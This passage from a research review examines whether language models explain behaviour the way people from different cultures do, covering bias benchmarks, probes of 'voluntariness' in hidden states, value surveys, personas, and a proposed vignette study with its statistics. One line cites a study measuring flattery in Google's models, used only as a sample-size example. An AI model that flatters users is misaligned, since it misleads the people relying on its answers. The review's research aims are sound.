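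When only one person appeared in the story, Raj and colleagues tested whether each group's score differed from zero. This test can show that one group's score is above or below zero, but evidence of bias requires testing the difference between groups. Suppose the score for women is 0.30 and reliably above zero, while the score for men is 0.25 and narrowly fails the same test. The true scores could easily be equal.

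In another version, two people had the same success or the same failure. Adding the second person made all three models attribute failure more to internal causes. Aya and Llama also attributed success more to internal causes, while Qwen did so less. For Black, White and Hispanic people, Aya and Llama shifted in this direction whoever the other person was, so the shift reflects a general change in how they explain outcomes and is not evidence of bias. Qwen's treatment of East Asians looks more like bias, because it was especially likely to attribute their successes to external causes when another person was present.

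A third version added an onlooker who offered their own explanation. The onlooker's identity sometimes changed a model's answer, but the results are hard to summarise. Identity made little difference to Aya by one measure, but by another, Aya's explanations of success were more sensitive to it than those of the other two models.

Raj and colleagues point out that none of the stories gives enough detail to say why the person succeeded or failed. The study can therefore show that a model treats groups unequally, but not that its explanations are mistaken. It also does not test whether models explain behaviour as people from different cultures do, because changing Wei's nationality changes the person being judged rather than the culture of the judge. If a model attributed Chinese people's failures to circumstances more often than Americans' failures, it might have absorbed a stereotype about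 Chinese people. The result would not show whether it had absorbed a Chinese way of explaining behaviour.

### Two reasons for the same advice

*A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (Shiotani, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2026) applies the idea of the ultimate attribution error to the reasons a model accepts. Its test, JUBAKU-v2, pairs answers that give the same advice for different reasons, and the model has to pick the unbiased one. In one item, the user cannot reach a personal seal on top of a cupboard and wonders whether to ask Mayuko, a Japanese woman, or Lucas, a Dutch man who is standing closer. Both answers recommend Lucas. One gives the reason that he is Dutch and therefore tall, and the other that he is nearby and free to help.

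Keeping the advice constant is a good idea, because a model might otherwise choose an answer for its usefulness. But the item is only loosely related to attribution, because Lucas hasn't done anything yet and there is no behaviour to explain. Choosing the biased answer means inferring a characteristic from his nationality, whereas correspondence bias means inferring one from an act. Shiotani and colleagues count both inferring characteristics from nationality and explaining away achievements as bias, so the total score mixes stereotyping with attribution.

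Claude 4 Sonnet chose the unbiased answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 98.1 per cent and GPT-4o 81.9 per cent. The researchers had kept only items on which GPT-4o first chose the biased answer, so its lower score partly reflects how they built the test. The 216 items come from only 27 situations, each presented in eight versions that vary the instructions and the order of the answers. GPT-4o changed its answer between versions in 22 of the 27 situations, and GPT-5.2 did so in two.

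This test measures whether a model can recognise a biased reason, because the prompt gave the models a definition of bias and asked them to apply it. A model that passes might still give a biased reason when nobody has asked it to look for one. High scores also do not mean that a model reasons as Japanese people do. Six native speakers, who could also answer that an item was undecidable, agreed with the researchers' label 72 per cent of the time on average, while the best models matched it much more often.

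One comparison resembles the experiments on distraction. A version of Qwen3 that answers immediately was right 48.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while a version that reasons first was right 95.8 per cent of the time. Shiotani and colleagues suggest that reasoning corrects an intuitive error, as attention does in people. But the two versions were also trained differently, and reasoning would help a model apply a written definition even if it had no biased first impression to correct. A test closer to the human experiments would vary how much one model reasons, without telling it what counts as bias.

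### People who act under orders

The fundamental attribution error is a failure to allow for a person's circumstances, which the tests of role and group leave unchanged. Yu and colleagues come closer to testing it, because some people in their stories act freely and others act under orders or pressure. Some of their 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame concern constructed vignettes, like the one about the general and the platoon leader, and others concern everyday conflicts that people described on a Reddit forum.

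The two experts who supplied the labels worked separately and chose the same level for 86.8 per cent of the original 8,800 questions. The researchers dropped the rest. The best result, Grok 4.3's 58 per cent, therefore measures agreement with the experts only on questions where they agreed with each other. For responsibility, always choosing the most common label would have matched about 41 per cent of the labels. Models were somewhat better at ranking the people in a story. For blame, the average correlation between Grok 4.3's ranking and the experts' was 0.70, so it often agreed with them on who deserved more blame without choosing the same level.

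Yu and colleagues report few results by language. There are 3,837 questions in English and 3,802 in Chinese. The experts agreed with each other about equally well in both, with a kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of 0.83 in English and 0.84 in Chinese for responsibility, and 0.81 and 0.82 for blame. The models' accuracy is reported only for the two languages combined, so it cannot show whether any model judged people differently in Chinese. The labels are not a cultural comparison either, because the same two bilingual experts judged both versions.

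Accuracy did vary with whether the person acted voluntarily. GPT-5-mini matched the experts on responsibility in 70 per cent of voluntary cases and 59 per cent of involuntary ones. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 67 and 57 per cent. On blame, the difference was about three points for Grok 4.3 and almost zero for GPT-5-mini. Accuracy counts judgements that are too harsh and too lenient alike, so these figures don't show which mistake the models made. Only excessive harshness towards people under orders would look like the fundamental attribution error. The most common label may also differ between the two kinds of case, which would make one kind easier to guess.

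### Reading "voluntariness" inside a model

Yu and colleagues looked for information about constraint in five smaller models, which have between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They counted obeying an authority as acting under constraint, even if nobody made an explicit threat.

A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Yu and colleagues recorded the hidden state, z, at the moment before the model wrote its judgement. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate from those numbers whether the act was voluntary:

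P(voluntary) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and b is a constant. In training, the researchers set w and b so that the estimates fit stories whose answers they already know. For the constructed vignettes, they trained each probe on seven kinds of event and tested it on an eighth kind, so it could not rely on details specific to one kind, such as a military exercise.

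The probes usually did better than chance in the middle and later layers. They were most accurate for intention and obligation, approaching 90 per cent in three of the models, while results for voluntariness varied more. When the researchers shuffled the labels before training, accuracy fell to about chance. In the three larger models, the probes were also more accurate at most layers than a classifier that used only sequences of letters from the story. In the two smallest, they did not consistently outperform it, so wording alone might account for some of the probes' accuracy in those models.

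A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for use, Yu and colleagues changed the hidden state and watched the judgement. The weights w point in a direction along which the evidence for a voluntary act grows. After removing the part of that direction that overlapped with the other factors, such as intention, they added a fixed amount of it to the hidden state or subtracted the same amount:

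new z = z ± 8v

where v is the remaining direction, scaled to a length of 1. If the model treats freedom as a reason for blame, adding v should raise the judgement and subtracting it should lower it.

Yu and colleagues set a strict standard. The judgement had to move the right way in more than half of the questions, and every change that was possible for a question had to work (a judgement that is already "high" can only fall). The effect also had to be larger than the effects of same-sized changes in a random direction and in a direction learned from shuffled labels. Voluntariness met this standard at some middle layers in all five models, though often for only one of the two judgements. Intention and obligation met it for both judgements in every model, at 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the layers.

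This is the most direct evidence in these studies that models take constraint into account, as a sensible observer should under Kelley's discounting principle. One limit is that the researchers chose the size of the change, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not how much weight a model ordinarily gives to an order.

The other limit is that each person's role in the vignettes fixed whether their act was voluntary. The researchers varied what people knew, and in some stories what they intended or could prevent, but a soldier who carries out a command is under constraint in every version. The probe may have learned to detect subordinates, and changing the hidden state may have made the model treat someone more like a commander. The Reddit stories are less regular, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. A cleaner test would keep the soldier and the strike the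 same and change only whether he had orders or acted on his own initiative.

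## Value surveys of models and instructions to answer as a member of a culture

Many psychologists trace the cultural difference in attribution to individualist values, so a model whose answers reflect these values might also explain behaviour by people's character. Researchers have measured the values in models' answers much more often than their attributions, and most find that the answers resemble those of people in Western countries. But values are distinct from attributions, and some of the evidence on values is weaker than it looks.

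### Advice for people in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas. In one, a failing student wants to leave the degree that their parents chose and paid for. Two other language models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the two ratings were averaged.

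The comparison with people came from the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to large samples in many countries. The study paired each dilemma with one survey question and converted each country's average answer into an "anchor" between 1 and 5. It then calculated

gap = score of the advice − anchor for that dilemma and country

For example, Nigeria's anchor for a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career is 2.40. If the advice to her scored 4, the gap would be 1.60.

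The average gap was 0.76 points, which the study interprets as the advice being more individualist than people in the same countries. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap (1.85), while Japan's was negative (−0.43). The study concludes that old stereotypes in the training text lead models to treat Japanese people as more group-minded than they are.

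These gaps are valid only to the extent that the anchors measure what the study says they measure, and most seem to measure something else. The table compares the study's labels with the questions that have those numbers in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Question | Label in the study | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence people have in the government |
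| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence people have in universities |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in people's lives |

Only the last label fits. The survey does ask about divorce, but that question is Q185 in the variable list of the World Values Survey (2023). The mistake is probably not just a misprint in the question numbers, because the anchors make more sense as answers to the questions in the right-hand column. On "divorce", for instance, Germany (2.35) scores as slightly less individualist than India (2.39). Japan scores the maximum of 5.00, which fits a question about respect for authority, since 80.6 per cent of respondents in Japan said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing (World Values Survey,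 2023).

Japan's anchor of 5.00 also shows a problem with the scale. According to the study, 5.00 means that a country's average is at the very top of the question's answer scale, so every Japanese respondent would have to have said "bad". Converting the actual answers gives about 4.6. Mexico also has an anchor of 5.00, on "authority", but the World Values Survey (2024) data for Mexico give about 4.1. The study seems to have placed countries relative to one another, with the most extreme at 1 and 5. If so, an anchor of 3 has no fixed relation to advice that a judge would call balanced, and the difference between an anchor and a judge's rating doesn't measure the distance between people and models.

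The scores don't depend on the anchors. Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives an average score of about 3.8, so the judges rated the advice as fairly individualist. Advice to Japanese users averaged about 3.7, also on the individualist side. Japan's negative gap therefore comes from its high anchors and is poor evidence of a stereotype. However, both judges were language models that may share the biases of the models they rated, and nobody checked their ratings against those of people from the ten countries.

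The anchor problem doesn't affect the comparison between languages either, because the answers compared are for the same country. When the prompt named the user's country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not change reliably.

### Answers beyond every country's average

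In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 World Values Survey questions directly to Claude Sonnet 4. The answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States ranked fourteenth (0.77).

On 31 of the 47 questions that Claude answered more than once, its answer was outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. For example, it rated homosexuality as justifiable at 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Any person who answers 10 is also outside that range, because a country can average 10 only if everyone there answers 10. Pourdavood also deliberately picked questions on which countries disagree most.

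Some of the extreme answers are not individualist. On a scale from making incomes more equal (1) to giving greater incentives for individual effort (10), Claude answered 2, while national averages ranged from 4.37 to 9.37. A model's answers can favor personal freedom in marriage and religion and still oppose individualism in economics.

Pourdavood then turned the questions into requests for advice and added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Across 12 countries, this changed the values in the advice by an average d of 0.11. *When AI Speaks* reported much larger effects of naming a country, with d between 0.55 and 1.21. But its baseline was only ten answers per model with no country named, and the interval for Claude's effect included zero. Its judges were also told which country the user came from, so they may have read the same advice differently depending on the country.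 Pourdavood's judge saw the survey question and the advice but not the user's message, which named the country.

### Telling a model whose answer to give

A user who mentions living in Egypt is asking for advice that suits Egypt. With a persona instruction, the user asks for the answer an Egyptian would give. Switching the prompt language changes the words the model has to continue, but it makes neither request explicit, so it is unclear whose answer the user wants.

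Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several GPT models with national survey data for 107 countries and territories. They tested the models with and without the instruction "You are an average human being born in [country] and living in [country]". With GPT-4 and its two successors, the instruction brought answers closer to the survey data for 71 to 81 per cent of the countries and territories. Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan on a map of cultural values from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43.

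Lu and colleagues added a Chinese persona to their English attribution vignettes, using almost the same wording as Tao and colleagues' cultural instruction. The persona produced more situational answers, but these may not have been closer to Chinese people's answers, since Tao and colleagues found that this kind of instruction sometimes moves a model's answers further from those of the culture it names. They also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in other tasks.

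The best separation of persona from language comes from *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which gave value questions to ten models in 11 languages. Part of the material was a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede that yields six scores for each country, including one for individualism. For each model, the study correlated the individualism scores of its 11 national versions with those of the real countries. The average correlations were:

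| Prompt | Correlation with countries' individualism scores |
|---|---|
| Local language, answering as "a human" | 0.36 |
| Local language, answering as a person from the country | 0.59 |
| English, answering as a person from the country | 0.78 |

Assigning a persona worked better than changing the language, and it worked best in English. For two models, Mistral and Qwen, language alone produced negative correlations (−0.31 and −0.25), while the English persona produced strong positive ones (0.74 and 0.84). This may be because the models were trained mostly on English text. That text also includes many discussions of Hofstede's country scores, so a model might reproduce the ranking from its training data. A high correlation also doesn't show that the scores themselves are accurate, since a model could rate every country as too individualist and still rank them correctly.

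Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave the same questionnaire to two DeepSeek models and four GPT models. They measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the differences on all six scores. Switching from English to Chinese reduced the six models' total distance from China by 15 per cent. Giving the models a Chinese persona in English reduced it by 30 per cent, and doing both reduced it by only 22 per cent. Both DeepSeek models, though made by a Chinese company, were closer to the United States than to China under every combination of language and persona.

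Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models in a companion study, *The American Ghost in the Machine*. With no persona, five of the models gave answers closest to American ones. Personas for six countries brought seven of the eight closer to the intended countries overall. But every model told to answer as a French person gave answers closer to American ones than to French ones.

The exact distances are not very reliable. Hofstede's formulas contain constants that researchers choose themselves, and changing a constant moves a model closer to one country and further from another. Without a persona, DeepSeek-V3's distance from the United States was 68.5 in one study and 97.1 in the other. Each distance also combines six scores, so a model can move closer to China overall without becoming more accurate about individualism.

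### An early test with American and Korean personas

In August 2023, for *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer a ten-item personality questionnaire as an adult from the United States or South Korea. They gave it the questionnaire in English or Korean and collected 1,000 answers for each combination of persona and language. Each trait is scored from 2 to 14. The table shows how much Korean and American scores differed among people, and what changed in GPT-4's answers.

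| Trait | People | GPT-4, persona and language changed | Persona only (in English) | Language only (American persona) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.41 | −0.44 | −1.14 | +0.62 |
| Agreeableness | −0.96 | −0.74 | −0.29 | −0.86 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.38 | −1.00 | −0.14 | −0.86 |
| Emotional stability | −1.30 | −0.54 | −0.11 | −0.30 |
| Openness | −2.30 | −0.72 | −0.47 | −0.24 |

GPT-4 matched the direction of the human difference on all five traits when both persona and language changed. On extraversion it also matched the size, but only because the Korean persona lowered the score far too much and the Korean questionnaire wrongly raised it. For conscientiousness, nearly all of the change came from the language. A study that changes both at once could therefore reproduce a human difference even if neither change has the effect it has in people.

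GPT-4's answers also varied too little. The standard deviation of extraversion was 2.90 among Americans and 0.99 in GPT-4's answers as an American, even though Niszczota and colleagues had set the temperature to its maximum of 2. As a result, almost the same difference in points gave a d of 0.15 in people and 0.34 in GPT-4. A thousand answers from one persona therefore can't show how much Koreans differ among themselves or how far they overlap with Americans.

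### Stereotype or knowledge

When a persona changes a model's answers, the model may be drawing on accurate information about a country or on a popular image of it. Sometimes the popular image is obvious. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Gemini, asked to think of an ideal job as a Dutch person, described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulips and cheese factories. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

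Niszczota and colleagues doubt that stereotypes explain their results, because national stereotypes are often wrong and would not reproduce real differences. That argument is weaker for extraversion, where the Korean persona in English exaggerated the difference nearly threefold. It also can't rule out a stereotype that happens to be right about the direction of a difference.

Attribution is a good test of whether a model is repeating a stereotype or answering as people in that culture do, because the popular account, that East Asians don't make the fundamental attribution error, is simpler than the data. If a model with a Japanese persona attributes nearly everything to circumstances, it is probably repeating the popular account. If its attribution index on Kitayama's vignettes is lower than with an American persona but still positive, its answers are closer to those of Kitayama's Japanese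 students, though it might be recalling the published results.

### From values to attributions

Even if a model really does favour individualist values, it could still explain behaviour mainly by circumstances, because a value concerns what people should do or want, and an attribution concerns why they did something. For example, an adviser who thinks the student is failing the degree because the parents chose the wrong subject will probably say to leave, which is individualist advice based on a situational explanation. An adviser who blames laziness may say to stay and work harder for the family's sake, which is collectivist advice based on a dispositional explanation.

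Hofstede's individualism score is even further from attribution. Luther and Brown give the formula as

individualism = 35 × (security − personal time) + 35 × (respect − interesting work) + constant

Each term is an average rating of how important something is in a job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). People score high if they care more about personal time and interesting work than about job security and having a job that family and friends respect. The ratings don't measure how people explain behavior, such as whether they attribute a colleague's lateness to carelessness or to a delayed train.

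Individualism might still predict attribution even though the questions differ, but in people, measures of values and thinking style are only weakly related within a country. The closest test in models is old and gives little support for such a link. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questionnaires on how people see themselves and how they think. GPT-4 scored higher than earlier human samples on independence (5.32 against 4.73 out of 7) but also slightly higher on holistic thinking (5.01 against 4.87), although independence is usually associated with analytic rather than holistic thinking.

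The six items in the holistic questionnaire that are closest to attribution cover whether behaviour comes from the person or from the person's interaction with the situation, but Jin and colleagues reported only the overall score. Some of the high scores may also come from a tendency to agree with statements, since GPT-3.5 scored far above the human samples on both independence (6.98) and interdependence (5.85).

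To test the link properly, researchers would have to measure values and attributions in the same version of a model, under the same settings, with each combination of language and persona. They could then check whether the personas that raise a model's individualism score also raise its attribution index, and whether more individualist models have a higher index when given no persona. The comparison between models needs a large sample, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant with eight models, and about 0.36 with 30. Versions of one company's model are too alike to count as separate cases. People from the same countries would also have to answer both sets of questions, because models might show a strong link between individualism and attribution that people don't.

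## How to test a model for cultural attribution patterns

Existing studies of models vary the prompt language, the persona or the people in the story. None of them both varies the person's circumstances and gives the same vignettes to people in two countries. An experiment that did both would need about 100 short vignettes and about 500 people in each country for the human comparison.

### Choosing the claim

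The data a researcher needs depend on the claim. Testing the most modest claim, that a model favours dispositional explanations, requires separate dispositional and situational ratings across many vignettes. The zero point of the attribution index depends on how the statements are worded, so the claim is clear only when the model's answers are compared with another respondent's answers to the same items.

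A stronger claim is that a model neglects a constraint stated in the vignette. To test this, a researcher needs to write versions of a story that differ only in whether the person had a choice, then ask the model both why the person acted and what the person is like. The researcher should also ask the model to estimate how many people would have done the same, because if many would have resisted, constrained behaviour can still justify a conclusion about the person's character.

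Claiming that a model reproduces a human cultural difference requires the most evidence, because it also requires answers from people in both populations. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, likewise asks for more evidence for more ambitious claims. To describe a model's pattern of answers, researchers must show that the pattern is stable across repeated runs and rewordings. To say that a model simulates a population, they need data from that population. To compare average ratings directly, they must also show that people and the model use the scale the same way, so that a 5 means the same thing from both.

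### A vignette with and without a constraint

This vignette does not come from any published study:

> Emma Clark grew up in Chicago and works at the front desk of a public swimming pool. At twenty to nine one evening, a boy of about twelve comes back to the desk. He has left his glasses in the changing room and asks whether he can go in and get them. The changing rooms stay open until nine, and the manager leaves it to the staff whether to let visitors back in. Emma tells him that he can't go in and should come back tomorrow.

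In the constrained version, a different sentence replaces the one about the manager:

> A chemical leak closed the changing rooms at eight, and the fire service has ordered the staff to let nobody in.

The two sentences are about the same length, and everything else stays the same. A third version keeps the sentence about the manager but stops before Emma answers. This gives a baseline for how helpful respondents assume a receptionist to be before they know what she did. Almost anyone would turn the boy away during a chemical leak, so her refusal in the constrained version is hardly any evidence about her, and her ratings should be close to the baseline.

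Respondents then answer these questions, except that the baseline version needs only the first:

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| In general, how willing is Emma to help other people? (1 to 7) | Trait inference |
| How far did Emma's character cause her answer? (1 to 7) | Dispositional attribution |
| How far did the circumstances that evening cause her answer? (1 to 7) | Situational attribution |
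| Why did Emma give the boy that answer? | Explanation in the respondent's own words |
| Of 100 people who are very willing to help others, how many would have given the same answer in Emma's place? And of 100 who are unwilling? | Expected behaviour |
| Was Emma free to let the boy in? | Whether the respondent took in the constraint |

A model should answer each question in a new conversation, because an answer about Emma's character could otherwise influence its next rating. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes software with an option to ask a question without keeping the question or answer in the model's later context. People remember their earlier answers, so they should get the questions in random order.

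The prompt should cast the model as an outside observer throughout. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between two defensible courses of action. The models chose the more secular or freedom-minded option 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57 per cent of the time when acting on a user's behalf. The prompt should also let the model infer traits that the story does not mention.

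Half of the vignettes should describe admirable acts. If a model is simply kinder about people in Chinese, it will attribute their bad acts to circumstances and their good acts to character. In a test with only bad acts, this kindness would look like a situational style. With equal numbers of good and bad acts, the two effects roughly cancel in the average, and the difference between good and bad acts measures the kindness. In a good-act version of the pool story, Emma spends ten minutes helping the boy look for his glasses. The constraint could be a rule that staff must go with any child who has lost something and stay until the search is over.

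### Language, persona and nationality

Each of the three versions of the story should appear in every combination of language (English or Chinese), persona (none, an average American adult or an average Chinese adult) and character (American or Chinese). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 prompts for each vignette, or 3,600 for 100 vignettes.

In the version with a Chinese character, Wang Fang grew up in Chengdu. The pool is in an unnamed town in both versions, so its rules do not change with the receptionist's nationality. If Emma appeared only in English and Wang Fang only in Chinese, a difference in the answers could come from the language or from a stereotype about one of the women. Stereotyping is a real risk, because Raj and colleagues found that models explain success and failure differently for people of different nationalities. Testing both women in both languages helps separate the two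 explanations. It can also show whether a model judges foreigners differently, since Emma is a foreigner to most readers of Chinese and Wang Fang to most readers of English.

A test needs to vary persona and language separately because one cannot stand in for the other. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) asked eight models 600 questions about relationships and work. For each of 12 languages, they compared answers written in that language with answers written in English by a model playing a "native speaker" of it. The English persona answers contained more words of warmth and support but gave less concrete advice. When the models had to pick a course of action, they more often chose confronting the other person over a softer approach, such as mediation or compromise, if they were answering as English personas. The study included no answers from real speakers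 of these languages, so it cannot show which method is closer to what people would say.

### Checking the translation

The usual way to check a translated vignette is back-translation. One translator puts the vignette into Chinese, another who has not seen the original puts it back into English, and the researcher compares the two English texts. For example, the first translator might render "willing to help" as *lèyú zhùrén*, a set phrase for people who take pleasure in helping others. The second might translate that as "always glad to help", which is a stronger trait, so the researcher would look for a plainer Chinese phrase.

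Models can do much of the translating and checking. *RealityTest* (2026) used a separate request for each back-translation so that the model had no access to the original. It also asked its human participants whether the scenarios were clear. Only 2.2 per cent of responses gave a low score, with no significant difference between languages. Won and Hu generated 32 translations of each question, translated each one back four times, and chose one whose back-translations were consistently close to the original.

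They measured closeness with an automatic similarity score, which may not detect the difference between "often late" and "consistently late". Such a small difference can change the result in attribution research, so native speakers should also read every pair. About half of the vignettes should be written in Chinese first. If all the Chinese texts were translated from English, a model might respond to the slightly stiff style of a translation instead of the language.

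### Coding the explanations

Explanations in the model's own words can clarify its ratings, such as whether "the circumstances" meant the fire service's order or the boy's carelessness. Two coders should classify each reason as a lasting trait, a passing state, a belief or goal, an outside pressure, or the character of a group. Without the last category, a remark that a pool was badly run could be counted as situational.

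The coders should not know whether an explanation came from a person or a model, or which persona the model had. Yu and colleagues took a similar precaution, hiding the labels for features such as voluntariness from the experts who judged responsibility and blame. The original language of an explanation is harder to hide, but one solution is to translate a random half of the explanations from each language into the other, so that the language the coders read no longer reveals the original. The constraint cannot be hidden, because any good explanation of the refusal will mention the leak.

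Translation may change how an explanation reads, so coders should also classify a sample in the original language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared automated judgements of answers in six languages with judgements of the same answers translated back into English. The average result hardly changed, but the individual judgements correlated at only about 0.8. Translated explanations are therefore more reliable for comparing averages than for classifying single answers.

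### Asking people the same questions

Human participants should read the same vignettes and answer the same questions as the model. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates both the web page for people and the prompt for models from a single file, which prevents accidental differences between them. Each person should see only one version of any vignette, since someone who read about both the manager and the chemical leak would guess what the study was about. If 500 people in each country read 12 vignettes each, every version of each vignette would get 20 answers per country.

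Testing the new vignettes on people first is sensible because the cultural difference seems to depend on how vivid the constraint is. Klein's team found almost no difference between broad groups of countries in a task that only stated the constraint. If Americans and Chinese do not differ on the new vignettes, there is no human difference for a model to match.

Comparing countries is also not quite the same as comparing prompt languages, because people in two countries differ in much more than language. A third group of bilingual people, randomly assigned to answer in English or Chinese, would be a closer parallel to a model that answers in both.

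The agreement between people's own answers also indicates how closely a model can be expected to match them. Wu and colleagues split the participants in each experiment into two random halves and measured how well one half's average answers predicted the other's. For text experiments, R², the share of variation in one set of averages that the other accounts for, was 0.93. The best of the 50 models reached 0.59 when compared with people. A model with an R² below 1 could therefore still match people as well as they match each other, but none of the models tested so far does.

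High correlations can hide the difference a researcher cares about. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked people and five models about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Llama-3.1-8B's average ratings of the doctor's character in the four versions correlated at 0.92 with people's, yet it rated the doctor who kept quiet (4.09) almost the same as the one who went to the press (4.08).

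A model can also agree with people about a person's character but disagree about their motives. All five models, like people, rated the doctor more highly for reporting the fraud. But reporting it hardly changed people's ratings of the doctor's wish to help others (−0.01 on a six-point scale), while it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. A test of attribution should therefore compare trait inferences, both kinds of causal rating and the explanations, because a match on one does not guarantee a match on the others.

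### Scoring the drop in trait inference

The most useful score is how much the trait inference weakens when the story includes the constraint. The numbers below are invented average ratings of how willing Emma is to help others, reversed so that a higher number means a harsher judgement.

| Respondents (invented data) | Baseline, no answer yet | Refused freely | Refused under orders | Drop | Share of the inference removed |
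|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, English prompts | 3.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 45% |
| Model, Chinese prompts | 3.3 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 67% |
| American participants | 3.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 50% |
| Chinese participants | 3.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 80% |

The drop is 0.2 points larger when the model is tested in Chinese than in English, and 0.4 points larger for Chinese participants than for American participants. By this measure, the model's difference between languages is half the size of the difference between the human groups, and in the same direction.

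The last column divides the drop by the whole inference from the free refusal. For the model in English, that is

(5.4 − 4.4) ÷ (5.4 − 3.2) = 1.0 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 45%

A tendency to answer near the middle of the scale affects the drop but not this share, because it shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally. The share differs between the languages by about 21 percentage points for the model and 30 for people, so by this measure the model seems to show about 70 per cent of the human difference. A researcher should report both measures. The share becomes unreliable when people infer little from the free act, because the bottom of the fraction is then close to zero.

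All four groups still judge Emma more harshly under orders than at baseline, by 1.2 points for the model in English and 0.4 for the Chinese participants. Whether this is a mistake depends on how many helpful and unhelpful people each group estimates would do the same under orders. Suppose the model estimates that 98 of 100 helpful people and 99 of 100 unhelpful people would have turned the boy away. Her refusal then multiplies the odds that she is unhelpful by only 99 ÷ 98, or about 1.01, so a rise of 1.2 points is inconsistent with the model's own estimates. If its estimates were 60 and 95, her refusal would raise the odds by more than half, and judging her somewhat more harshly would be reasonable.

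A difference between languages in the drop is an interaction, meaning that one factor (language) changes the effect of another (the constraint). Wu and Dreher cite a study that re-ran 156 psychology and management experiments on language models. The models reproduced simple effects more reliably than interactions, and often exaggerated effects. A model may therefore allow for constraints in general but still fail to reproduce the cultural difference.

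### Why repeated answers are not participants

A hundred answers from a model look like data from a hundred people, but they mostly repeat the same judgement. What matters is the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in answers that lies between vignettes instead of between repeated answers to the same vignette. If a researcher collects m answers to each vignette,

effective sample = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

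With 12 vignettes, 100 answers to each and a ρ of 0.8, this gives 1200 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.8), or about 15. So 1,200 answers are about as informative as 15 independent ones. Further repeats would not help, because the effective sample can never exceed the number of vignettes divided by ρ, which is also 15 here. Spreading the same 1,200 answers over more vignettes helps a great deal:

| Vignettes | Answers to each | Effective sample if ρ is 0.8 |
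|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 15 |
| 60 | 20 | 74 |
| 100 | 12 | 122 |
| 300 | 4 | 353 |

A value of 0.8 is realistic for some tasks. In Didenko and colleagues' study, ρ ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 at a temperature of 0, so the 6,338 to 11,200 answers from each model were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found values between 0.50 and 0.93 on another task, which made ten repeated ratings equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Even a much lower correlation matters. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's models, ρ was 0.17. The 8,830 answers were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

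The formula applies to an average over vignettes. When the same vignettes appear in both languages, a story rated harshly in both adds nothing to the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* (2026) therefore uses this correction for comparisons between different prompts, but not for comparisons between models that answered the same prompts. The important quantity for a language effect is how much the effect varies from one vignette to another.

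Suppose the drop differs between languages by an average of 0.2 points, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 across vignettes. With 12 vignettes, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.65, even with unlimited answers to each vignette. With 100 vignettes, it would run from 0.04 to 0.36.

A mixed-effects model, a regression that lets effects differ between vignettes, handles this directly:

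rating = b₀ + b₁C + b₂L + b₃CL + (u₀ + u₁C + u₂L + u₃CL) + error

Here C is 1 if Emma is under orders and 0 if she is free, and L is 1 for Chinese and 0 for English. The b terms are averages over all vignettes, and the u terms are one vignette's departures from them. In the invented data, b₀ is 5.4, b₁ is −1.0, b₂ is −0.3 and b₃ is −0.2. They add up to 3.9, the average rating in Chinese under orders. The term b₃ is the difference between the two languages in how much the rating drops under orders. Many analyses include only u₀, which lets some vignettes get harsher ratings than others but assumes that language and constraint have the same effect in all of them. Leaving out u₃ would make b₃ look more certain than it is. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) traces such errors to the "fixed-effect fallacy", a known problem in psychology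 in which researchers treat the items they used as the only possible ones.

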